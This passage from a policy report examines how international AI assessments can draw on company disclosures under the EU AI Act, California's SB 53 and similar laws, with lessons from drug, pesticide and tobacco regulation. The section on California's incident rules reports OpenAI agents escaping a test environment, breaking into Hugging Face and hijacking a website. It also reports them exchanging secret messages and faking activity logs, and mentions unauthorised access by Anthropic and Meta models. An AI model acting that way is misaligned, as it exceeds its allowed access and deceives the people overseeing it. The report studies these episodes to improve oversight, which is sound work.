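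Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). One likely difficulty is that the Act applies to models on the EU market, and one of the two OpenAI models involved was unreleased. The companies still have a strong reason to cooperate. In September, a spokesman for the Commission said the Commission could restrict or even recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

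The EU also has its own scientific panel of 60 independent experts, which first met shortly before enforcement began, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The panel can alert the AI Office to a dangerous model. It can also ask the Commission to demand information from a developer when the panel needs it for its work. The Commission may decline, and the experts must keep what they learn confidential, but the UN panel has no comparable way to get a company's records.

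### California

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) separates what a developer must publish from what it must tell the state in confidence.

A large developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it decides whether a model is dangerous, how it uses outside assessors and how it manages risks from models used only inside the company. With each new model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outsiders took part. It can publish this information in a system card.

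The law makes these documents more trustworthy. It prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made in good faith and on reasonable grounds. A developer that redacts information must keep the original for five years and, as far as it safely can, describe what kind of information it removed and why, so readers can at least tell that the evidence exists.

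But the developer still chooses the tests. An analysis by the California State Assembly noted that the bill sets no specific standards for the disclosures. The developer must summarise results only for the assessments in its own framework. It can stop reporting a test by dropping it from the framework, if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

The law also covers only part of the evidence that assessments need. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage, in a single incident involving weapons, crimes an AI commits without human supervision, or loss of control. It does not require companies to report how chatbots affect lonely users or how AI changes their customers' hiring.

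The law's confidential disclosures concern internal models, which outsiders know least about. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page has a secure portal for these summaries and for incident reports. Only staff with a specific need to know may read the summaries, and both the summaries and the incident reports are exempt from public-records requests.

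### The incident that nobody had to report

The first serious test of these rules came in July 2026, when OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face.

California's law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. The first is catastrophic harm. The second is tampering with or theft of a model that results in death or injury, and the third is loss of control over a model that results in death or injury. Stealing a leading model therefore creates no duty to report if nobody is hurt. The fourth kind, which doesn't require anyone to be harmed, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

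Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, thought the incident might meet each condition individually but doubted that it met them all. One condition was arguably met because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking ability, not to provoke an attack on a real company. Deception was less clear, because the agents may just have used every means available, and the public did not know whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. The catastrophic-risk condition was the hardest to meet, since nobody was injured and the financial damage was limited.

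On 10 August, a senior official from the Office of Emergency Services told legislators that the incident "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. Later that month, METR and Redwood Research, another AI research group, reported that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. This is good evidence of deception that was not public when the official spoke. Lawyers could still argue about catastrophic risk, but the order of events shows a flaw in the rule. Reports are supposed to help officials decide whether to investigate, but officials may need to investigate to learn whether an incident is reportable.

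A report might not have revealed much anyway. The state's form covers the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. Arnold and Llerena list what an investigator would want to know, including whether OpenAI had seen similar incidents before, how hard it was to stop the agents and how quickly the company alerted those affected.

Voluntary access also left some of these questions unanswered. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research study only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how well it had investigated the breach. As a result, they described in detail what the agents did but reported much less about what the company did.

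OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered new safety rules that revive parts of SB 1047, a stricter bill he vetoed in 2024, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). An order to state agencies cannot change SB 53's definition of an incident, so a similar breach might still go unreported.

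### New York, Illinois and Washington

New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days under California's SB 53, but it is not much broader than the California law. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, after amendments that brought it closer to SB 53. The original bill allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, and the final version cut both by 90%.

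Illinois has passed a similar law, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with the other two. All three states define a critical safety incident identically, so an event that falls outside one state's definition falls outside them all. New York's biggest advantage may be a new office in its Department of Financial Services that can write rules. If that office asks for fuller reports, companies will probably find it easiest to give other states the same information.

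The federal government could override these state laws. In December 2025 the White House issued an executive order against state AI laws, which relies on Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, but a court could strike one down and Congress could replace it. A bipartisan group in Congress has drafted a Great American AI Act that would impose federal disclosure duties, according to the Washington Examiner's *Fears rise about models breaking containment following OpenAI hack into Hugging Face*. SB 53 already gives way to federal law where the two conflict, and it allows California to accept reports made under a federal rule that is at least as strict.

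### China and South Korea

For China's security assessment, a provider follows technical guidance from 2024. It tests its model with at least 2,000 questions and checks that the model refuses at least 95% of those it should refuse. The authorities publish the names of registered services but not their scores. Chinese regulators may therefore have comparable results for hundreds of models, though mostly on forbidden content.

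A separate Chinese rule, in force since November 2025, gives most network operators four hours to report a serious cybersecurity incident. It applies whether or not AI was involved, so it would cover some attacks by AI agents, but it would not cover a near miss inside a laboratory.

South Korea's AI Basic Act requires developers of the largest systems to assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to incidents, and send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The ministry can investigate and order corrections. The maximum fine is trivial for a frontier developer, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

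### The first filings

California accepts system cards as transparency reports, so the first public filings there have mostly been the system cards that companies were already publishing, with the same gaps in their accounts of elicitation.

The clearest early dispute was about whether OpenAI had followed its own framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI had rated the model High for hacking ability, and its framework seemed to require safeguards against misaligned behaviour at that level. OpenAI said that it was complying with the law, that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant those safeguards for models that could also work on their own for long periods. Outsiders could make this accusation only because the law required OpenAI to publish and follow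 its framework. But the episode gives companies a reason to write vaguer frameworks.

Officials have said little about the confidential filings. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. An international panel is unlikely to be able to tell either. Outsiders also cannot see the EU's model reports, and New York's law has not produced any filings yet.

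*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough study of how to implement California's SB 53. It supports the law as a way to generate evidence for later policy, but concludes that the state needs better evaluation and more information about serious incidents. Several contributors have ties to the state or to AI developers. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a co-author, co-led *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which shaped the law, and has since joined Anthropic. Another co-author now works for the Office of Emergency Services, and an adviser to the study has moved to OpenAI.

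### Demands on individual companies

Governments can also demand documents from individual companies. In October 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency wanted documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, according to Axios, it also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The FTC is using its existing consumer-protection power over unfair or deceptive practices, so it did not need a new AI law.

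The FTC can subpoena emails, drafts and test logs that no disclosure law requires developers to disclose. But it investigates whether a company broke the law, not how often models misbehave, and it normally keeps the documents confidential. US law allows it to share some files with foreign law-enforcement agencies, but this permission does not extend to scientific panels.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November, alleging that a lack of safeguards led to the Hugging Face breach, according to CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). If the case goes to trial, the exhibits could make public the answers to questions that METR and Redwood Research agreed not to ask, but a settlement could leave those questions unanswered. Members of Congress have also demanded key records from OpenAI, with little success.

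### Voluntary reporting between countries

The closest thing to an international reporting system is voluntary. In 2023, the G7, a group of seven large democracies, agreed on a code of conduct for AI developers through its Hiroshima process. Since February 2025, the OECD has invited companies to answer a common questionnaire about how they follow the code, and it publishes their answers. About 20 organisations took part in the first round, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several Japanese companies.

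An assessment can cite these answers freely, and because companies answer the same questions, their answers are easier to compare than their system cards. However, the questions are mainly about policies and procedures, so a company might explain how it tests for dangerous capabilities without reporting any scores. The OECD also does not check whether the answers are true.

In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office announced on 30 November that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies that includes China, to seek a "Manchester Compact". The compact would cover disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, human oversight and beneficial uses of AI. It is still only a proposal, and Britain has no disclosure law for frontier developers. The compact would add little to the Hiroshima process if it merely endorsed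 disclosure, but it would fix two of the largest gaps in the current laws if it set a common definition of an incident and let regulators share reports with the UN panel.

### What an international assessment can use

Writers of an international assessment can use anything that developers publish under these laws, including frameworks, transparency reports and training data summaries. This is mostly the kind of evidence the writers had before, but the laws better guarantee that developers will publish it for each new model and will not include deliberate falsehoods.

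From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and governor an annual report with anonymised totals of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The first could be available in time for the UN panel's next report in May.

According to Mission Local, SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face breach, the unauthorised access by their models that Anthropic and Meta later disclosed, or a May incident in which OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website. California could therefore report a total of zero incidents for a year in which the press described at least four. An assessment that cites the total should also give the legal definition of an incident. Because the totals are anonymised, writers will not know whether a total above zero includes events they have already counted from news reports.

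The UN panel and Bengio's team mostly cannot see the confidential files. The EU has the most permissive rule on sharing them. Article 78(5) of the AI Act lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with regulators in other countries if the two sides have a confidentiality agreement. Arnold and Llerena see this as a way for the United States to learn from European filings. But the provision does not cover the UN panel or Bengio's team, because neither is a country's regulator.

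California's law lists the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies as recipients of incident reports, but no foreign government or international body. Summaries of internal-use risks are even more restricted, because the sharing provision does not mention them. Arnold and Llerena find such limits confusing, since these summaries may contain early signs of danger that the federal government would need to know about. China's rules require officials to protect business secrets and do not mention sending filings to a foreign panel.

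SB 53 would also give little help to an employee who wanted to inform an international panel directly. Its new whistleblower protection covers staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. It protects their disclosures to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, but not to members of the UN panel.

None of these provisions gives a regulator a clear right to pass a developer's confidential evidence to an international assessment. Regulators could still publish more totals from the files they hold. The AI Office, for example, could state how many model reports it has received, how many described tests without safeguards and how many included outside evaluations. These figures would show assessors how typical the published system cards are without revealing any company's secrets.

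### Cost, box-ticking and guarded records

Cost is a weak objection to the reports that these laws now require. Frontier developers can easily afford to fill in a four-item form, and most already write system cards. Duplication is a fairer complaint, because a developer could soon have to report a serious cyberattack by a model to New York within three days, to Brussels within five and to California within 15. But New York and California require the same four items, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Arnold and Llerena suggest that companies could send a brief notice first and a full report once they have dealt with the incident.

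The complaint that disclosure becomes box-ticking is stronger, at least in California. A company can write an undemanding framework, follow it exactly and publish a summary that reveals almost nothing. SB 53 does not require annual outside audits, as SB 1047 would have. Even a thin filing gives the attorney general a dated statement to compare with other evidence later, but somebody has to obtain that evidence. The EU is in a better position because the AI Office can test a model itself, though after only four months of enforcement it is unclear whether it will do so often.

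It is harder to know whether disclosure laws make companies more guarded in their internal records. Staff who expect a regulator or a court to read their notes may write fewer of them, or let lawyers run an investigation so that the company can claim legal privilege. Missing records leave little trace, so nobody can measure how often this happens. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Anthropic and Meta disclosed their own incidents within days of OpenAI's announcement, although California's law did not require them to. But California later sued OpenAI over the breach, which may make other companies more careful about what they admit.

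Lawmakers can reduce this problem by requiring a minimum amount of testing, so that at least some records exist. They can also keep reports confidential or publish only anonymous totals, as California does with incidents. Confidentiality probably makes companies more candid with regulators, but it keeps the evidence from the people who write international assessments.

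## How chemicals, medicines and tobacco were assessed from industry evidence

Drug companies run trials of their own drugs, pesticide makers pay for safety tests of their own products, and tobacco companies once knew more about the dangers of smoking than they admitted. Regulators and scientists have spent about half a century learning to assess such products without simply trusting the maker. Some of their methods would work for AI, but others depend on conditions that AI lacks, such as a product that stays the same for years and tests that most experts accept.

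### Antidepressants

A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States must register in advance the trials it intends to rely on and give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the results, including those of failed trials. Doctors mostly read journals, where the company can choose which results to publish. In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008), Erick Turner and colleagues compared the FDA's evidence with the journal evidence for 12 antidepressants, which companies had tested in 74 trials with 12,564 patients.

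| FDA's conclusion | Trials | Published with the same conclusion | Published as if positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | Not applicable | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

The published articles covered 51 trials, of which 48, or 94%, seemed to show that the drug worked. The FDA judged that only 38 of 74 trials, or 51%, showed this. The published results exaggerated the drugs' effect by 32% overall, and by 11% to 69% for individual drugs. The researchers could not tell whether companies had withheld the unfavorable results or journals had rejected them.

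Failed trials can be published as successes without anyone inventing data. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases*, which covers the original 74 trials and 31 later ones, describes ten cases in which the published article left out unfavourable outcomes or swapped the main outcome for a secondary one. Combining trials can also hide poor results. *Hiding negative trials by pooling them* reports that 23 of the original 74 trials appeared only in articles that pooled several trials, and that these articles seldom gave the separate results. An AI developer can hide a bad score in the same way by reporting only an average across many safety tests.

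Researchers could detect all this because the FDA had the complete list of trials. Probably nobody outside the AI companies has such a list for a frontier model.

### Registering a study before it starts

In 2005 leading medical journals began refusing to publish trials that sponsors had not registered publicly before enrolling patients. A 2007 US law then required sponsors to post many of their results. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the antidepressant study for four newer drugs. Journals accurately reported all 15 positive trials and 7 of the 15 negative ones, compared with about a tenth of the negative trials of the older drugs. Published results exaggerated the newer drugs' effect half as much as they had the older drugs' effect.

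The list of trials in the same study suggests that registration helped get negative results published. Of the 15 negative trials, eight had a number in a public registry, and all eight were published in a journal in some form. Only one of the other seven was. The unregistered trials were probably older, so other changes in medical publishing may explain part of the difference. Even among the eight registered trials, two were published in a way that made negative results look positive.

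A registry for AI tests could work in much the same way. Before testing a model, the developer would file the set of questions, the version of the model, the prompts and tools it planned to use, the number of runs and the score it would consider concerning. It could file sensitive details under seal, with a date. Readers of the system card could then see which registered tests had no published result. To keep up with monthly releases, a developer could register one plan for a whole series of models and file a short notice for each new model or retired test.

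A bigger problem is that AI developers can easily run a test before registering it. The typical trial of the newer antidepressants had about 440 patients, and no company would run a trial that size in secret before deciding whether to register it. An AI developer can run many question sets in an afternoon, register the ones whose results it likes and run them again. Registration would therefore help most with slow or expensive tests, such as trials in which people attempt laboratory work with a model's help, and with tests run by outsiders.

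### Tamiflu

By 2009 the US government had stockpiled nearly $1.5 billion worth of the influenza drug Tamiflu. Health agencies in the United States, Europe and Australia said it would prevent complications such as pneumonia. *The Imperative to Share Clinical Study Reports* (Doshi, Jefferson and Del Mar, 2012) traced most, and perhaps all, of these claims to one 2003 article that combined ten trials by the manufacturer, Roche. The FDA knew of the same trials, concluded that they did not show fewer complications, and made Roche print this on the label. But it never publicly challenged the other US agencies. The agencies' agreement looked like strong evidence, although they were largely repeating one company's analysis.

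Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical research, had relied on the same article in 2006. Three years later a Japanese paediatrician, Keiji Hayashi, pointed out that journals had published only two of the ten trials. Cochrane's reviewers asked Roche for the rest. Roche offered a contract that would have required them to keep the data and the contract's existence secret. The reviewers declined because they could not have shown readers the basis for their conclusions.

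In December 2009 Roche promised in a medical journal to release the full reports within days. It sent about 3,200 pages, a fraction of the total, and over the next two years gave a series of reasons for sending no more. It questioned the reviewers' independence, for instance, and told them they already had everything they needed. In 2011 the reviewers got tens of thousands of pages from the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which approves drugs for the European Union. Even EMA lacked the full reports of at least 15 trials, apparently because it had never asked for them. Roche handed over its full reports in 2013.

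A full report contains the trial's plan, its amendments and detailed tables of results, and can run to thousands of pages. The reviewers found serious side effects in these reports that the journal articles had left out, as well as trials they hadn't known about. When they regraded 14 trials using the full reports, they changed 34 of 62 "low risk of bias" judgements to "high", and no "high" judgement improved.

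Jefferson, Jones and colleagues (2014) based Cochrane's new review, *Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in healthy adults and children*, on the full reports. They concluded that Tamiflu shortened adults' symptoms from about 7 days to 6.3, but found no good evidence that it prevented serious complications or kept people out of hospital. In 2006 Cochrane had thought it did prevent complications.

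The argument continued after the new review. *Debate Regarding Oseltamivir Use for Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* points to a later analysis, funded by Roche, which found that oseltamivir (Tamiflu) benefited only patients who had influenza. Cochrane had counted everyone in the trials, including people with other illnesses. Some observational studies also suggest that the drug prevents deaths among the severely ill, whom the trials mostly didn't cover. Full access to Roche's evidence mostly settled what happened in its trials, but not how well the drug works in other patients.

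The dispute lasted about five years, and the trials were ten years old when it began. The result was still useful because pharmacies were selling the same drug. Assessors who won access to an AI developer's test records after five years would learn about a model the company had long since replaced.

### How Europe opened its trial files

EMA's change of policy began with a different request, made in June 2007, when researchers at the Nordic Cochrane Centre in Denmark asked for the trial reports on two slimming drugs, orlistat and rimonabant. EMA refused in order to protect the manufacturers' commercial interests. It later added that removing patients' personal details would take too much work, because the file on one of the drugs filled about 500 volumes of 300 to 400 pages each.

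The researchers complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions. The Ombudsman's staff inspected the reports and found neither the composition of the drugs nor any other commercial secret. EMA agreed to release the reports in August 2010, more than three years after the request. By then rimonabant was off the European market because of its psychiatric side effects.

EMA adopted a new policy on access the same year, and by 2013 it had released more than 1.9 million pages on request, according to *Sharing clinical trial data on patient level*. Companies resisted; AbbVie, for example, sued in 2013 to stop EMA from releasing three reports on Humira, its best-selling anti-inflammatory drug, according to the European Ombudsman's *Decision on own-initiative inquiry OI/3/2014/FOR*. *Clinical Trial Data Transparency in the EU* (Zemła-Pacud and Lenarczyk, 2023) explains that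 the EU's courts eventually rejected the argument that such reports are confidential as a whole.

Since October 2016, EMA has also published reports without waiting for a request. EMA's *Clinical data publication* sets a target of 60 days after the decision to approve a drug. The policy also covers applications that EMA rejects or the company withdraws, so a company can't keep unfavourable results private by withdrawing its application. EMA stopped publishing most reports at the end of 2018, when it was moving from London to Amsterdam, and did not resume until 2023, after the pandemic. EMA's *Key figures in 2025* lists 5,370 documents published that year.

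A company that wants to black out a passage must justify the redaction to EMA. Commercial redactions amounted to only 0.01% of the pages in the policy's first year, according to Zemła-Pacud and Lenarczyk. Anthropic, by contrast, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about how fast the company was improving its models. The two cases aren't fully comparable, because a trial report doesn't explain how to make the drug, whereas details of Anthropic's research might well help a rival. But EMA's experience suggests that companies claim fewer secrets when someone else has to approve each claim.

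Competitors read what companies release. Most of the early requests to the European Medicines Agency (EMA) for documents came from drug companies, lawyers and consultants, and in 2025 the drug industry still sent the largest share of 732 requests. Drug law limits the harm from disclosure by barring competitors from using the data to get their own products approved for some years. AI developers have no such protection, so they have a stronger reason to keep their training methods secret.

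### Audited laboratories and a shared accountant

In the 1970s, US inspectors discovered that Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, which tested drugs and pesticides for many manufacturers, had invented results and replaced dead animals without recording it. The FDA responded in 1978 with rules called Good Laboratory Practice, and the OECD adopted an international version in 1981. A laboratory must write a plan before the study, put one person in charge, keep the raw data and have staff who are not involved in the study check the work. Government inspectors visit laboratories to check that they comply. Separate guidelines prescribe the design of standard tests, such as how long a cancer study in rats should last. Manufacturers still pay for the studies, but they have less freedom to choose an easy test or withhold an unfavourable result.

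The record-keeping rules would suit AI well. A computer can save every prompt, answer and score automatically, which is cheaper than storing tissue samples, and an inspector could check that no runs were missing. The prescribed test designs are harder to copy, because regulators can use the same kind of rat study for decades, but a test of hacking ability may become too easy within a year. An inspector could therefore certify that a developer had run a test honestly, but often could not certify that the test was worth running.

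*Novel strategies and new tools to curtail the health effects of pesticides* argues that regulators give little weight to studies outside these laboratory rules, even when the science is sound. Similar rules for AI could do similar damage if assessors began to prefer certified company tests to academic work. Academics often find new ways around a model's safeguards because they aren't following a standard procedure.

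From the 1970s, the main producers of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which damage the ozone layer, reported their output to an accounting firm, now called Grant Thornton, which published only the combined totals. Atmospheric scientists used the totals to estimate how much gas was escaping, and international ozone assessments relied on them. The totals left out some countries, including the Soviet Union and China, so scientists had to add estimates for those.

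AI companies could report numbers of incidents, or the share of computing power they use for internal research, in the same way. The method needs more than two companies, because with only two, each could subtract its own figure from the total and learn the other's. It worked for CFCs partly because scientists could measure the gases in the air and compare the amounts with what the producers had reported. Chip sales and electricity use might provide a similar check on computing power, but outsiders have no comparable way to check the number of incidents inside a company.

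### Glyphosate

In March 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classified the weedkiller glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans". Later that year the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) concluded that glyphosate probably does not cause cancer, and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reached a similar conclusion. A common explanation is that IARC relied on public research while the regulators also used the manufacturers' unpublished studies.

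Tarazona, Court-Marques and colleagues (2017), in *Glyphosate toxicity and carcinogenicity*, found only one published cancer study of pure glyphosate in rats, and it showed no significant increase in tumours. IARC therefore took most of its animal evidence from six company studies that regulators had summarised publicly. EFSA had the original reports of those studies and five further studies.

Tarazona and colleagues, who worked for the European and German regulators, think the additional evidence helps explain the different conclusions. A workshop described in *Conducting evaluations of evidence that are transparent* attributed them more to how the assessors interpreted the same animal studies. Tumours may become more common as the dose rises even though no single group of dosed animals differs significantly from the undosed group. EFSA and the EPA discounted several such trends. The EPA's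 own guidelines accept either a significant trend or a significant difference from the undosed group as enough to rule out chance, so requiring both made it easier to miss a real danger.

The US EPA and IARC disagreed more sharply over whether glyphosate damages genes. Benbrook (2019), in *How did the US EPA and IARC reach diametrically opposed conclusions*, counted the tests that each agency cited.

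| Substance | Manufacturers' tests that found damage | Published tests that found damage |
|---|---|---|
| Pure glyphosate | 1 of 52 | 35 of 52 |
| Weedkillers containing glyphosate | 0 of 43 | 49 of 65 |

Much of the gap may come from the choice of test rather than from suppression. Over half of the manufacturers' tests were for mutations in bacteria, a routine requirement. Of the 29 tests for direct DNA damage from pure glyphosate, 27 came from published research. Journals may also have favoured positive findings. Benbrook has testified as a paid expert for people suing Monsanto, glyphosate's original maker, but the counts come from the assessors' tables, so others can check them.

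IARC assessed hazard, which is whether a substance can cause cancer, instead of risk, which also depends on how much of it people encounter. Kabat (2019) criticises this choice in *Who's Afraid of Roundup?*. The choice explains part of IARC's disagreement with the EPA, which judged glyphosate at the doses people normally get from food, while IARC also considered farm workers, who may be exposed to far more. Assessing hazard instead of risk explains little of the disagreement with EFSA, because European regulators classify the hazard before they estimate exposure, and they already disagreed with IARC at that stage.

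Nobody can say exactly how much of the disagreement came from access to evidence and how much from interpretation. The choice between company and published studies probably explains much of the dispute over gene damage. For tumours in animals, interpretation seems to have mattered at least as much as access. Having the companies' files does not always make assessors more lenient. Tarazona and colleagues compared 53 pesticides that both IARC and the EU had classified. The two agreed on about half. Of the rest, the EU was stricter on 14 and IARC on 11.

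Likewise, AI assessors could see every company record and still disagree if some were judging what a model can do and others were judging how much harm it will cause.

In March 2019 the EU's General Court ruled in two cases that EFSA had been wrong to withhold the manufacturers' glyphosate studies. Farmers spray glyphosate into the environment, and the court held that the public interest in knowing the effects of such emissions outweighed the companies' commercial interests. Since March 2021, EU law has required EFSA to publish the studies that support an application early in the assessment, when outsiders can still comment. Companies and laboratories must also notify EFSA of each study before they begin it. An application can be delayed by six months if the company, without good reason, leaves out a notified study or submits one it never notified.

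A six-month delay would be a severe penalty for an AI developer, since rivals might release several models in that time. But EFSA can impose the delay only because a pesticide needs approval before anyone may sell it. The disclosure laws that now cover frontier developers in the EU and California don't require approval before a model is released.

A duty to submit studies also doesn't cover whatever the regulator didn't think to request. Evidence in the American lawsuits over Roundup, Monsanto's best-known weedkiller, indicated that by the early 2000s the company's scientists knew, but did not tell the EPA, that other ingredients were probably helping glyphosate pass through the skin faster than the agency assumed.

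### Tobacco

Tobacco companies had no duty to submit their research. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recounts that strong evidence linking smoking to lung cancer appeared in the 1950s, while the companies' own studies confirmed the danger. One executive wrote, "Doubt is our product", and the companies publicly emphasised uncertainty and paid for research that would keep the question open.

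Outsiders learned the details from leaks and lawsuits. In 1994 an anonymous source sent about 4,000 pages of documents from the tobacco company Brown & Williamson to Stanton Glantz, a professor in California. The documents included a 1963 memo in which the company's lawyer called nicotine addictive, three decades before tobacco executives denied this to Congress. Philip Morris documents later showed that in the 1980s a laboratory the company owned in Germany had found the smoke drifting from a cigarette's tip to be more toxic than the smoke a smoker inhales. The company published none of these results at the time.

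In 1998 the four largest American tobacco companies settled with 52 state and territorial attorneys general and agreed to pay an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over the first 25 years. Settlements that year also required them to open their litigation files. An archive at the University of California, San Francisco now holds millions of the documents.

Forced release produced franker evidence than any of the other methods, but the evidence came about four decades late. A court case over a frontier model might take several years, and by then the documents would contain little about the newest systems. Assessors could still use them to check whether a company's earlier public statements had matched what its staff knew, which would help them decide how far to trust its current statements.

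### Influence on the assessors

The tobacco documents also revealed attempts to influence the WHO. An expert committee led by Thomas Zeltner, a Swiss health official, reported in 2000 that tobacco companies had worked for years to undermine the organisation. They had secretly paid supposedly independent experts, kept ties with WHO consultants and tried to turn other UN agencies against its tobacco work. The committee could not measure how much harm this had done.

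IARC was one of the targets. Its study of passive smoking cost about $2 million over ten years, and Philip Morris planned to spend that much in a single year to counter it. The study, published in 1998, found that non-smokers married to smokers had a 16% higher risk of lung cancer, but the result was not statistically significant. Before the study was published, a British newspaper had reported that passive smoking did not cause cancer.

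The WHO's tobacco treaty, in force since 2005, requires governments to protect their health policies from the industry's interests. Its guidelines advise officials to meet companies only when strictly necessary, and openly. Manufacturers must tell governments what their products and the smoke contain, and the public must be told about the toxic substances. But even this treaty does not require companies to disclose their unpublished research. The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it.

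The treaty's limits on contact would be a poor model for AI assessments, because the writers need corrections and evidence from developers. Openness about contacts and interests would be easier to adopt. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, note that EMA publishes its experts' declarations of interest in a searchable database, while the UN panel's preliminary report included none for individual members. They found no evidence that anyone had captured the panel, but they criticised it for warning against developers' self-assessment and then relying on developers' evidence without explaining how it had corrected for its source. Publishing declarations would not solve that problem, since writers with no ties to industry would still have to use the industry's figures.

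### Objections to the comparison

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* mainly concludes from tobacco that companies should disclose their internal risk assessments and outsiders should verify them, because a company can distort public understanding even when good evidence is available. The report adds that openness about safety could protect developers from lawsuits. Recent experience gives this point little support, since California sued OpenAI over a breach that the company had announced itself, although the tobacco companies paid far more after decades of concealment.

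The antidepressant trials are probably a better comparison for AI than tobacco, because they involved useful products and ordinary commercial incentives, and the published record was still badly skewed. Cigarette makers denied the danger of their products, while OpenAI and Anthropic have publicised some of their models' most alarming abilities. The California report acknowledges that motives may differ, and notes that many AI companies have published safety frameworks. But a company can exaggerate its model's power and still hide how often its safeguards fail.

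The choice of cases may also make secrecy look worse than it usually is. People remember tobacco because it killed millions, but few people write histories of companies whose private files contained nothing alarming. The California report partly corrects for this with short accounts of successful regulation, including seat belts and building codes.

Independent evidence is also harder to gather for AI than it was for tobacco. The US Surgeon General's 1964 report on smoking reached the right conclusion from published research, without the companies' files, because outside researchers could compare smokers with non-smokers. Outsiders can study the users of a released chatbot in the same way, but they can't study a model that only its developer uses, or a catastrophe that has not yet happened.

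## Proposals for confidential access by an international panel

A company could let a few outsiders see, in confidence, the models and records that it keeps from the public. Several groups have suggested that an international scientific panel receive company information in a similar way. Most explained why the panel needs the information but said little about who would read it, where, or under what rules.

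### The proposals so far

A few days before the Bletchley summit, *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023) called for a body inspired by the UN's climate panel. Two of its seven authors, Mustafa Suleyman and Dario Amodei, ran AI companies at the time, and a third, Eric Schmidt, had run Google. Under the proposal, the panel would protect companies' intellectual property well enough that "all major actors feel comfortable sharing information at a high level of detail". The published summary doesn't explain how the panel would do this, and it doesn't require companies to share anything. The panel would have no regulatory power, so companies would decide what it saw.

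Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) made a more practical proposal in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, following a July 2024 workshop held by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative and the Carnegie Endowment. They noted that Bengio's report had no way to use proprietary or classified data, and suggested "trusted intermediaries" that would collect data from companies, remove or combine anything sensitive, and pass on the result. State testing institutes seemed well placed to do this, although those with regulatory powers might have a different relationship with companies. The paper left the details to others.

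A month later, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), by the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, recommended a scientific panel under the UN. It cited the imbalance of information between AI companies and everyone else as one reason for shared scientific work, and described the UN as a "safe harbour" where researchers could exchange ideas. But the recommendation lists only the reports that the panel should write, and includes no right to see company data.

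Oxford's AI Governance Initiative returned to the subject during the negotiations over the panel. *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) called for an industry council that would meet the panel's experts at least three times a year and comment on drafts. Up to three people with industry or civil society ties could also join each working group. Morse, Trager and Lall thought regular meetings might lead companies to share more, but they did not discuss confidential access. They also proposed that a council of 40 governments could change the annual report's wording by a two-thirds vote. This would make confidential access harder, because governments voting on a finding would probably want to see the secret evidence for it.

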